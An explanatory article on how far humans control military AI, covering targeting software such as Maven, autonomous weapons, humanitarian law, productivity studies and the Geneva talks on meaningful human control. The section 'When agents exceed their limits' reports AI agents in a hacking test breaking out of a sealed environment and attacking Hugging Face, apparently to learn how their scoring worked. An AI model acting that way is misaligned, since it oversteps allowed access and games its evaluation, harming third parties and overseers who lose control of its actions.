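# Arguments for and against human control over military AI decisions

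## The military decisions in dispute

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage for targets, to recommend strikes and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets without further human approval. The dispute over human control is about which of these steps a person must still perform, and how much knowledge, time and power to change the outcome that person must have. Governments, officers, lawyers, AI companies and campaigners have argued about it for more than a decade, often using the term "killer robots". That term leaves out much of the AI now in military service, which sorts data and gives an officer a list of options but does not fire weapons.

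### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Officers call the steps in a strike the "kill chain". According to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, most projects to automate targeting follow one standard American version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The question of control is easier to examine if the process is divided into the steps where a person may have a say: detection, identification, selection, approval, attack and damage assessment.

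Suppose an enemy truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a shed. The US military would probably handle it in Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, built by the data company Palantir. Computer-vision models scan live video from drones and satellites, and when one detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. There is now too much data for people to do this step alone. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. People still decide where to point the sensors and which boxes deserve a closer look.

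Someone then has to identify the object in the box, which might be a launcher, a crane or a decoy. Maven cross-references open sources with military databases, Defense One (2026) reported, and large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can search thousands of earlier detections for a pattern, such as a truck that returns to the same shed every night. Human analysts are still responsible for confirming the labels. CSIS describes that check as quick and straightforward, which saves time but raises the concern that analysts could confirm a wrong label.

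Selection means deciding whether this launcher is worth a strike now and what to strike it with. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In an online demonstration that Al-Monitor (2026) described, a Pentagon official showed how the software turns an observed threat into a set of options for a commander. The commander can reject the whole list, but the list still partly determines the choice, because the commander may never think of an option that the software left out.

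At the approval step, a commander, often with legal advice, judges whether the strike is lawful and whether to order it. The order can go out from the same screen, whereas the path from target to action used to run through eight or nine separate systems, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026. An armed force could technically hand approval to software too, with a rule as simple as "strike anything with the label *launcher*". The dispute centres on whether to do so, and pace is a large part of it. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so this average doesn't measure how long any one officer had to review a target.

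Software may steer the munition during the attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that loiters and then dives on its target, could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing the radio link, although a human pilot flew it until the final dive. Before the dive, the operator may be able to call off the attack.

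After a strike, someone has to assess its effects. Maven's users watch them through the same sensor feeds, and Defense One lists damage assessment among the platform's core functions. People then decide whether to strike again, stop, or open an investigation if civilians are among the dead. An error in the assessment can lead to another strike, because a launcher that the software wrongly marks as intact may go straight back on the target list.

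### Three kinds of decision

In the launcher example a person gave the order, so Maven served as a *decision-support system*, which is software that proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a person. Once a person activates an *autonomous weapon*, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator intervening in those steps. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system".

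An officer who approves a strike in Maven approves an attack on a particular launcher at a particular place and time, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon approves attacks on a type of target within some area and period. The person activating the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, bases much of its legal analysis in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) on this point.

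Rules for autonomous weapons often leave out decision-support systems. The ICRC excludes these systems from that position paper and lists them as a separate concern in *Artificial intelligence in military domain*. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Members of the House Armed Services Committee want the Pentagon to extend it to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, called that a "big change".

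Heads of government and a few senior commanders make the third kind of decision, whether to escalate a war or launch nuclear weapons. AI could provide early warning, intelligence summaries or a ranked list of responses. Much of this would technically be decision support, but the stakes justify treating it separately. A targeting staff can learn from a bad strike and correct the next one, but nobody can count on that chance after a nuclear launch.

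Arguments about one kind of decision do not easily apply to another. The need to hit an incoming missile within seconds is a good reason to let a ship's gun fire by itself, but it is no reason to let software decide whether the ship's country should go to war.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of decisions. Just Security roughly matches the first two positions to categories in the Pentagon's directive, and the third follows from the same scheme.

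| Position | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve each attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | A drone that finds a target and waits for the operator's consent |
| On the loop | Can stop an attack but need not approve it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | A ship's close-in gun against missiles |
| Out of the loop | Does neither after activation | Autonomous weapon without supervision | Israel's Harpy, a drone of the early 1990s that hunts radar emitters |

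*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reported that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly includes weapons that a supervisor can override. In the Pentagon's official statements, the term therefore covers weapons with a human on the loop.

The human's position also depends partly on orders rather than engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. A change of instructions could turn the drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

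Even "in the loop" is ambiguous. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single tank. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to search the area for individual tanks.

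US policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite such a rule, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but this describes current practice, which may change. The same Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revealed that the US military had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine covers future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

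An autonomous weapon does not need AI. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, defines a weapon's *target profile* as the set of conditions under which it applies force, and every weapon that picks its own targets needs one. A landmine's profile may simply be enough weight on a plate. The mine has no computer, but it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because, after a soldier lays it, no one chooses whom it kills. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software, according to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. Heavy use of AI without an autonomous weapon is just as common, as when officers plan a strike with Maven and a pilot carries it out.

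AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, and it allows much broader target profiles. According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons other than mines only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, with an operator watching who can intervene.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in this debate.

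*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. A missile launcher is an easy case because it is military by nature. In a harder case from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. Its status can change within hours even though it looks exactly the same to a sensor.

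*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. If the launcher is in an empty field, there is no civilian harm to weigh. If the crew parks it beside an occupied apartment block, the commander must weigh the probable deaths in the building against what the loss of one launcher would mean to the enemy that day.

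*Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimize civilian harm and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a bus full of passengers stops next to the launcher while the missile is on its way, the operator must divert the missile if that is still possible and the expected deaths would now be excessive.

In the ICRC's reading, a person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make all of these judgements in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out while active. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins and ends.

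Decision-support systems raise a different problem, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander can have the picture on the screen at the right moment and still not really judge the target. An analyst who has confirmed two hundred correct yellow boxes in one shift may just glance at the next one and approve it even if it contains a bus. The human approval is then only a formality. The revised American doctrine cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but automation bias weakens that oversight, so putting a person in the loop cannot be the whole remedy. Several targeting experts hope that more software might help. For instance, an automatic comparison with public maps could flag an anomaly for a human to review.

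### Two claims about AI and war

Some people who have run wars support a military version of the broad claim that AI makes people more creative and productive and is no threat in itself. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that he had too few analysts to process the information they collected, and he favours using AI in target selection for that reason.

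The other claim is that humans must keep control of critical military decisions. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Governments have so far agreed only to keep talking, as Anews reported after their November conference. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, humanitarian organisations say that the decision to kill, and the responsibility for it, must stay with people.

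A person can believe that AI is only a tool and still want humans to control it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, comes close to this view. He notes that the US military has long used automation in targeting, and he draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The case for human control also doesn't depend on machines being hostile or running out of control. Many states have banned anti-personnel landmines, which have no intelligence or aims, because of the harm they cause when nobody chooses the victim. If AI is only a tool, its effects depend on how people use it, and rules on human control try to govern that use.

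Even if AI is useful and harmless in itself, concluding that human control is unnecessary requires a further premise. One is that the machine would choose at least as well as the officer. Another is that war will become too fast for the officer to choose at all. This second premise has already entered American doctrine, which holds that the speed of future warfare, together with adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

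## Evidence that AI helps people, and its limits

The best-known argument that AI helps people and is no threat in itself comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks (the technique behind today's AI), has argued much the same in recent interviews. With the steps written out, the argument is roughly this:

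1. AI is a tool that people build, own and direct.
2. It raises human ability at almost anything that takes intelligence.
3. It has no drive to harm anyone, because it is not alive and has no goals of its own.
4. Therefore AI is no threat in itself, and people should adopt it widely.

In TVN24's *"Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy". Ekspert uspokaja*, LeCun describes AI as another set of tools that makes people more effective, no different in kind from the products of earlier technological revolutions. He expects everyone to become a boss with a staff of AI systems. LeCun and Andreessen both have a stake in the matter, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and LeCun has founded one.

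Andreessen applies the argument directly to war. He writes that wartime leaders make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information, and that AI advisers will reduce death rates "dramatically" by helping them make better ones. This is separate from the claim that machines would themselves fight more lawfully than soldiers. He gives no evidence about war, so his prediction depends on the general argument.

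In the text on the site of his firm, a16z, he does accept one danger, that AI will make it easier for "criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments to do bad things". He proposes to respond with existing criminal law and with AI for defence. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, likewise worries less about AI itself than about people who use it to oppress and kill others. But criminal law is a weak answer to a hostile government, because police cannot arrest an army.

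### Programmers with and without AI

Programmers are the best group for testing whether AI raises human ability, because they adopted it early and their work leaves a dated record of every change. For the same reasons, results from programming probably overstate how much AI helps people in other occupations.

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI speeds up experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

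That slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, though both margins of error include zero. METR calls these figures weak evidence. The true gain is likely to be larger, because some programmers refused to join so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand.

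The programmers were experts doing familiar work, yet timing them showed that they had got even the direction of the effect wrong. A staff officer's impression that a tool saves time also needs to be checked against measured times.

A larger, longer study shows a clear gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the main program) per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level.

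Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. However, programmers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the company paid for unlimited use, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The gain was also much smaller, and possibly zero, in code from before 2022.

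The company got its speed partly by having people check less code. The extra code still had to pass review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. The rate at which programmers later reversed changes stayed flat, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would miss defects that take longer to surface.

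Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain reached finished products. They used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for programmers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

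| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The study largely leaves out software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

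Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. In their model, the work from one stage combines with human effort at the next, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (at zero, extra AI output could not replace any human effort). In a simple version with equal weights, finished output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 21%. Infinite code would raise it by only about 26%.

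A targeting staff could face a similar problem. If software proposes ten times as many targets, the staff can let the queue grow, add analysts and lawyers, or spend less time on each target. Only the last option lets them keep up with the software without adding people, but it weakens human control.

### Creativity and problem-solving

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the creativity experiment that most later work builds on. Some writers could use story ideas from AI. Evaluators rated their stories as more creative than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike, as *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts. *Epitome* (2025) describes a replication in Chinese with similar results, in which initially less creative participants gained the most.

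Newer studies have found similar results. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a large group of online participants wrote stories and scientific hypotheses. AI improved the individual pieces and saved effort, but variety across the group fell as more members used it. Something similar may be happening in science. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI published 67% more papers than others and received about three times as many citations, but the range of topics narrowed by about 5%. These figures are correlations, and productive scientists may simply adopt new methods sooner.

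The loss of variety depends partly on people's incentives. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials in which participants could use AI for creative writing. Participants rewarded for being original compared with their peers produced a more varied body of work than those rewarded for quality alone. They still used AI but copied less of its text word for word. The trials compared two sets of incentives, so they don't prove that the right reward restores all the variety that AI takes away.

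Variety matters especially in war because an enemy can prepare for a plan it expects. If every staff in an army consults the same model, each may write a better plan, but the army as a whole may become easier to predict. This is an inference, since the people in these experiments had no opponent, but it suggests that a commander should ask the staff for options before looking at the software's list.

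LeCun is optimistic about AI safety but more cautious about AI's ability to solve problems. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In both fields, checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. A programmer can run code against tests, and a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Experts still have to check a proof written in ordinary prose, so a new theorem that an AI system proves this way is unconfirmed until they do.

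Commanders can check few of their answers this way. No program can prove that a house contains a command post, or that destroying it will make the enemy withdraw. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it can find solutions people have missed, but weak evidence that an officer should trust a recommendation nobody can verify in time.

### When agents exceed their limits

In 2026, a string of incidents tested the optimists' claim that AI has no drive to harm. The incidents involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and should have stayed inside a sealed computer environment.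 METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, which he considers "totally preventable". He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that they got out because the sealed environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management.

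This reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI has no drive to harm. METR's account is consistent with that claim, because agents that break into a company to learn about a scoring system need not wish anyone ill. But Hugging Face still suffered a real attack, so a system is not safe just because it has no wish to harm.

The reply gives less support to the claim that AI is a tool people direct. OpenAI's staff set the task, but they did not choose the attack and for days did not know that their agents were behind it, so it is unclear in what sense they were directing the tool. If better design would have prevented the attack, then human direction depends on engineering and supervision, which can both fail. LeCun seems to accept part of this. He said in Seoul that AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft if it had proper safety standards, which is an argument for adopting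 such standards.

The incident is limited evidence because it happened during a test that told agents to hack, and it does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. It is relevant to military AI because it shows that a system can pursue its operators' goal by a route they never approved. An autonomous weapon with too broad a target profile could do the same.

### What carries over to war

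Some of the civilian evidence applies quite directly to armed forces. Officers write reports, search archives and maintain software, and there is little reason to think AI helps them less with this work than it helps civilians. A tool that reads quickly should also help with the shortage of analysts that Joseph Votel described, even if its users overestimate the benefit.

Andreessen's prediction about wartime deaths needs much more than this. It assumes that leaders cause so many deaths largely because they lack information and judgement. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, objects that nations at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that advanced AI would help them do it. This is too sweeping as a description of all wars, because many commanders try to spare civilians and could use better information to do so. But Jacobs is right that if an AI adviser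 makes leaders more effective, it will do so whatever their aims are.

People in the civilian studies could also learn of their mistakes quickly, which is seldom possible in combat. A programmer whose code fails a test finds out within minutes and can try again, but an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may not find out for months, or ever, if nobody can reach the site to see who was inside. Without that feedback, neither the officer nor the software's developers can learn which recommendations were bad.

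Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Demirer and colleagues define a commit as a reversible change, and a team that regrets one can restore the previous version. A software company can therefore sensibly review less and repair more, as the company studied by He and colleagues may have done without much harm. A commander cannot undo a missile strike, so the checking has to come first, and it will take up some of the time that AI saved.

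Finally, nobody was trying to make the programmers fail, whereas enemies in war hide, build decoys and study how the other side picks its targets. If an army learns that its opponent's software flags every truck that returns to the same shed at night, it can park a worthless truck there and hide a launcher in a school bus.

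## What meaningful human control means

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for having enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force to direct it and answer for it. A commander who unknowingly approves a strike on a decoy lacks such control because, despite making the decision, they have little influence over what the strike does. No treaty defines the phrase. The accounts offered by campaigners, philosophers and armed forces differ over how much control is enough and whether a person must control the weapon itself, the attack or only its effects.

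Two imaginary weapons illustrate the differences. The *radar hunter* is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into, much like Israel's Harpy. It searches a 10 km by 10 km square for air-defence radars, may strike only once, and destroys itself after two hours if it has found none. The *people hunter* is a group of armed drones that patrols a city for several days and attacks anyone who seems to be carrying a rifle, with no limit on the number of attacks. Both are autonomous weapons because a commander approves the launch but nobody approves the individual strikes.

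### The campaigners' demand

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on its own government's policy. British ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 objected that the promise meant little until they explained what counted as control, and it called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. In a second paper that November, it set out three requirements:

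- **Information:** the people who plan and carry out an attack need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects there, and why the system proposes a particular object as a target.
- **Action:** a person must do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and launch the attack must answer for the outcome.

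Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing for the group. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. But someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either. The demand for meaningful human control therefore also covers decision-support systems such as Maven, where a person approves every strike. Roff and Moyes conceded that "appropriate" or "sufficient" could replace "meaningful", and that any of these words would leave open what the control must consist of.

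Whether the radar hunter passes depends on what counts as an individual attack. If the attack is the whole two-hour mission, the commander can study the square beforehand, order the launch and answer for the result. If the attack is only the final dive, the commander cannot know why the weapon chose that radar, because the commander's last decision came before the weapon had found one. The people hunter fails on either reading, because a single launch covers an unlimited number of strikes and a commander briefed on the first day cannot know what the streets will be like on the third.

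### A standard for weapons already in service

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, and Michael Horowitz later oversaw its revision. Their *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from the weapons that armed forces already use. A soldier who launches a homing missile at a target over the horizon often has no control over it afterwards, yet few people object to such missiles for that reason. A definition of meaningful human control that most accepted weapons fail to meet would therefore be too strict.

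Their account also has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. Unlike Article 36's list, this one counts work that engineers and instructors finish years before the attack as part of human control.

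The radar-hunting weapon can pass this test if the commander has recordings of the enemy's radar signals from the day before and engineers have tested how often the weapon confuses those signals with a civilian airport's. The commander then knows enough to judge the launch, though not which radar the weapon will hit.

The people hunter might also have good engineers and a well-trained commander, but the commander could not know enough to make sure its strikes were lawful. Someone with a rifle may be a police officer, a wounded fighter or a soldier trying to surrender. The problem grows with the number of people the software examines. If it wrongly picked out a civilian only once in every 100,000 people, it would still pick out about ten in a city of a million, and it would examine many of the same residents again the next day. The radar hunter can make at most one wrong strike, whatever its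 error rate.

Horowitz and Scharre also asked whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a description of what people must do to obey the existing law of armed conflict, and governments still disagree. If meaningful human control is only a description, a weapon with little human control would be legal as long as it complied with existing law.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most systematic account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extended this idea from a single mind to a system of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions for meaningful human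 control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those facts changed so that there was no longer good reason to attack, the system would not attack. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and likely effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. This condition is meant to prevent a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

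Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon in flight. The commander of the radar hunter has reasons to destroy radars and to spare civilians. The weapon responds to the first reason by homing in on the radar's signal, but it doesn't respond to the second, so it dives even if a bus pulls up beside the radar. The commander can make up for this by choosing a stretch of desert where a bus is very unlikely to appear within two hours. Tracking then depends on the choice of place and time as much as on the software.

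The people-hunting weapon fails on tracking because its sensors often can't detect the facts that decide whether it may attack someone, such as an intention to surrender. It could still pass on tracing, because a commander who launches it knowing exactly how crude it is would be an obvious person to blame, even without having control over it.

The weakness of this account is that someone has to decide which reasons are "relevant". A weapon that kills civilians for a commander who wants them dead responds perfectly to that commander's reasons. The conditions help designers look for faults, but a treaty inspector would find them hard to apply.

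### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tried to turn the idea into practical measures in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). They sorted these measures into three groups:

| Kind of control | Typical measures | Radar hunter | People hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Type of target, duration, area, effects, a way to switch it off | One radar, two hours, 100 square km | Anyone with a rifle, several days, a whole city |
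| Limits on its surroundings | Use only where civilians are absent, or after warnings and barriers have kept them away | Possible in a desert or at sea | Close to impossible |
| Human supervision | An operator who watches and can intervene | Useful, if the radio link survives | Essential, and hard to sustain for days |

The measures can partly substitute for one another. If the enemy jams the radar hunter's radio link, the time limit and the empty desert still restrict the harm the weapon can do. The people hunter has few measures from the other two groups, so its supervisors would have to catch every error themselves.

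The ICRC has since proposed firm prohibitions as well. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as military radars. These rules could allow the weapon that hunts radars but would ban the one that hunts people, even over an empty desert.

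### The Pentagon's wording

The US Department of Defense avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes. The current version dates from January 2023. Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) still cites it, and AFP's *'A moral red line'?* (November 2026) gives the same wording as the American position.

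American officials have explained the terms "appropriate" and "judgment" in papers for the UN talks. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human involvement may vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. "Judgment" refers to decisions about whether, where, when and how to use a weapon, and does not imply that anyone steers it. France has a similarly flexible standard. A French admiral told AFP that commanders exercise "appropriate control", which varies with the context and with how critical the system is.

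The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The controls must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, and the Pentagon must test the weapon in realistic conditions. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. In most cases, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it is fielded.

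The radar-hunting weapon would probably satisfy these requirements. The weapon that hunts people would need the same approvals, but nothing in the formula rules it out. If a commander intended it to patrol a city for days, a weapon that did so would match the commander's intentions. The officials who review it could still refuse approval or conclude that the law of war forbids its use. The directive leaves that decision to the Pentagon, whereas the ICRC wants a rule that would settle it in advance.

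### What diplomats wrote in Geneva

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts drafts text and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report containing elements for a possible future agreement. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

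An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, is the best point of comparison. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The word "meaningful" appears nowhere in it, but its list of measures resembles the scheme of the ICRC and SIPRI. States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
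- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that it can be switched off in time, or can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The radar-hunting weapon could meet all five requirements, but the one that hunts people would fail the last, since people are not objects, and probably most of the others. The draft also prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

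By July 2026, the draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, as the ICRC's working paper shows. The July draft still limited the number of attacks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but the chair's proposals in the final week left out this limit, and several delegations tried to restore it. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report on other points.

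| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes up the system | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A "combination" of weapons and components "operating together" |
| Lethal effect | Not in the main definition; a system that can also be used without killing still counts | In the main definition: able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life" |
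| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Standard to meet | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |

The last three rows follow Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts. At a later meeting, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the standard a little more broadly as "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to a United Nations transcript.

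Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Negotiators added these words between the December draft and July, then removed them in September. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate had called some of them the foundation for meaningful human control. For example, a commander who cannot predict whether the radar hunter will ignore an airport's radar does not know what the launch order will do. The chair says the adopted text still requires that people can understand how the weapon works in use and what effects to expect, so the loss is only partial.

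### What the new definition leaves open

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes which systems count as lethal autonomous weapons. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the phrase "operating together" makes it hard to tell which components belong to such a system. A military weather station may supply a missile battery with data, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated. They might still be "operating together". In a network, the sensors that find and confirm a target and the weapon that fires may differ each time. Software that normally just advises officers could then become part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. The chair maintained that "operating together" meant the same as the phrase it replaced.

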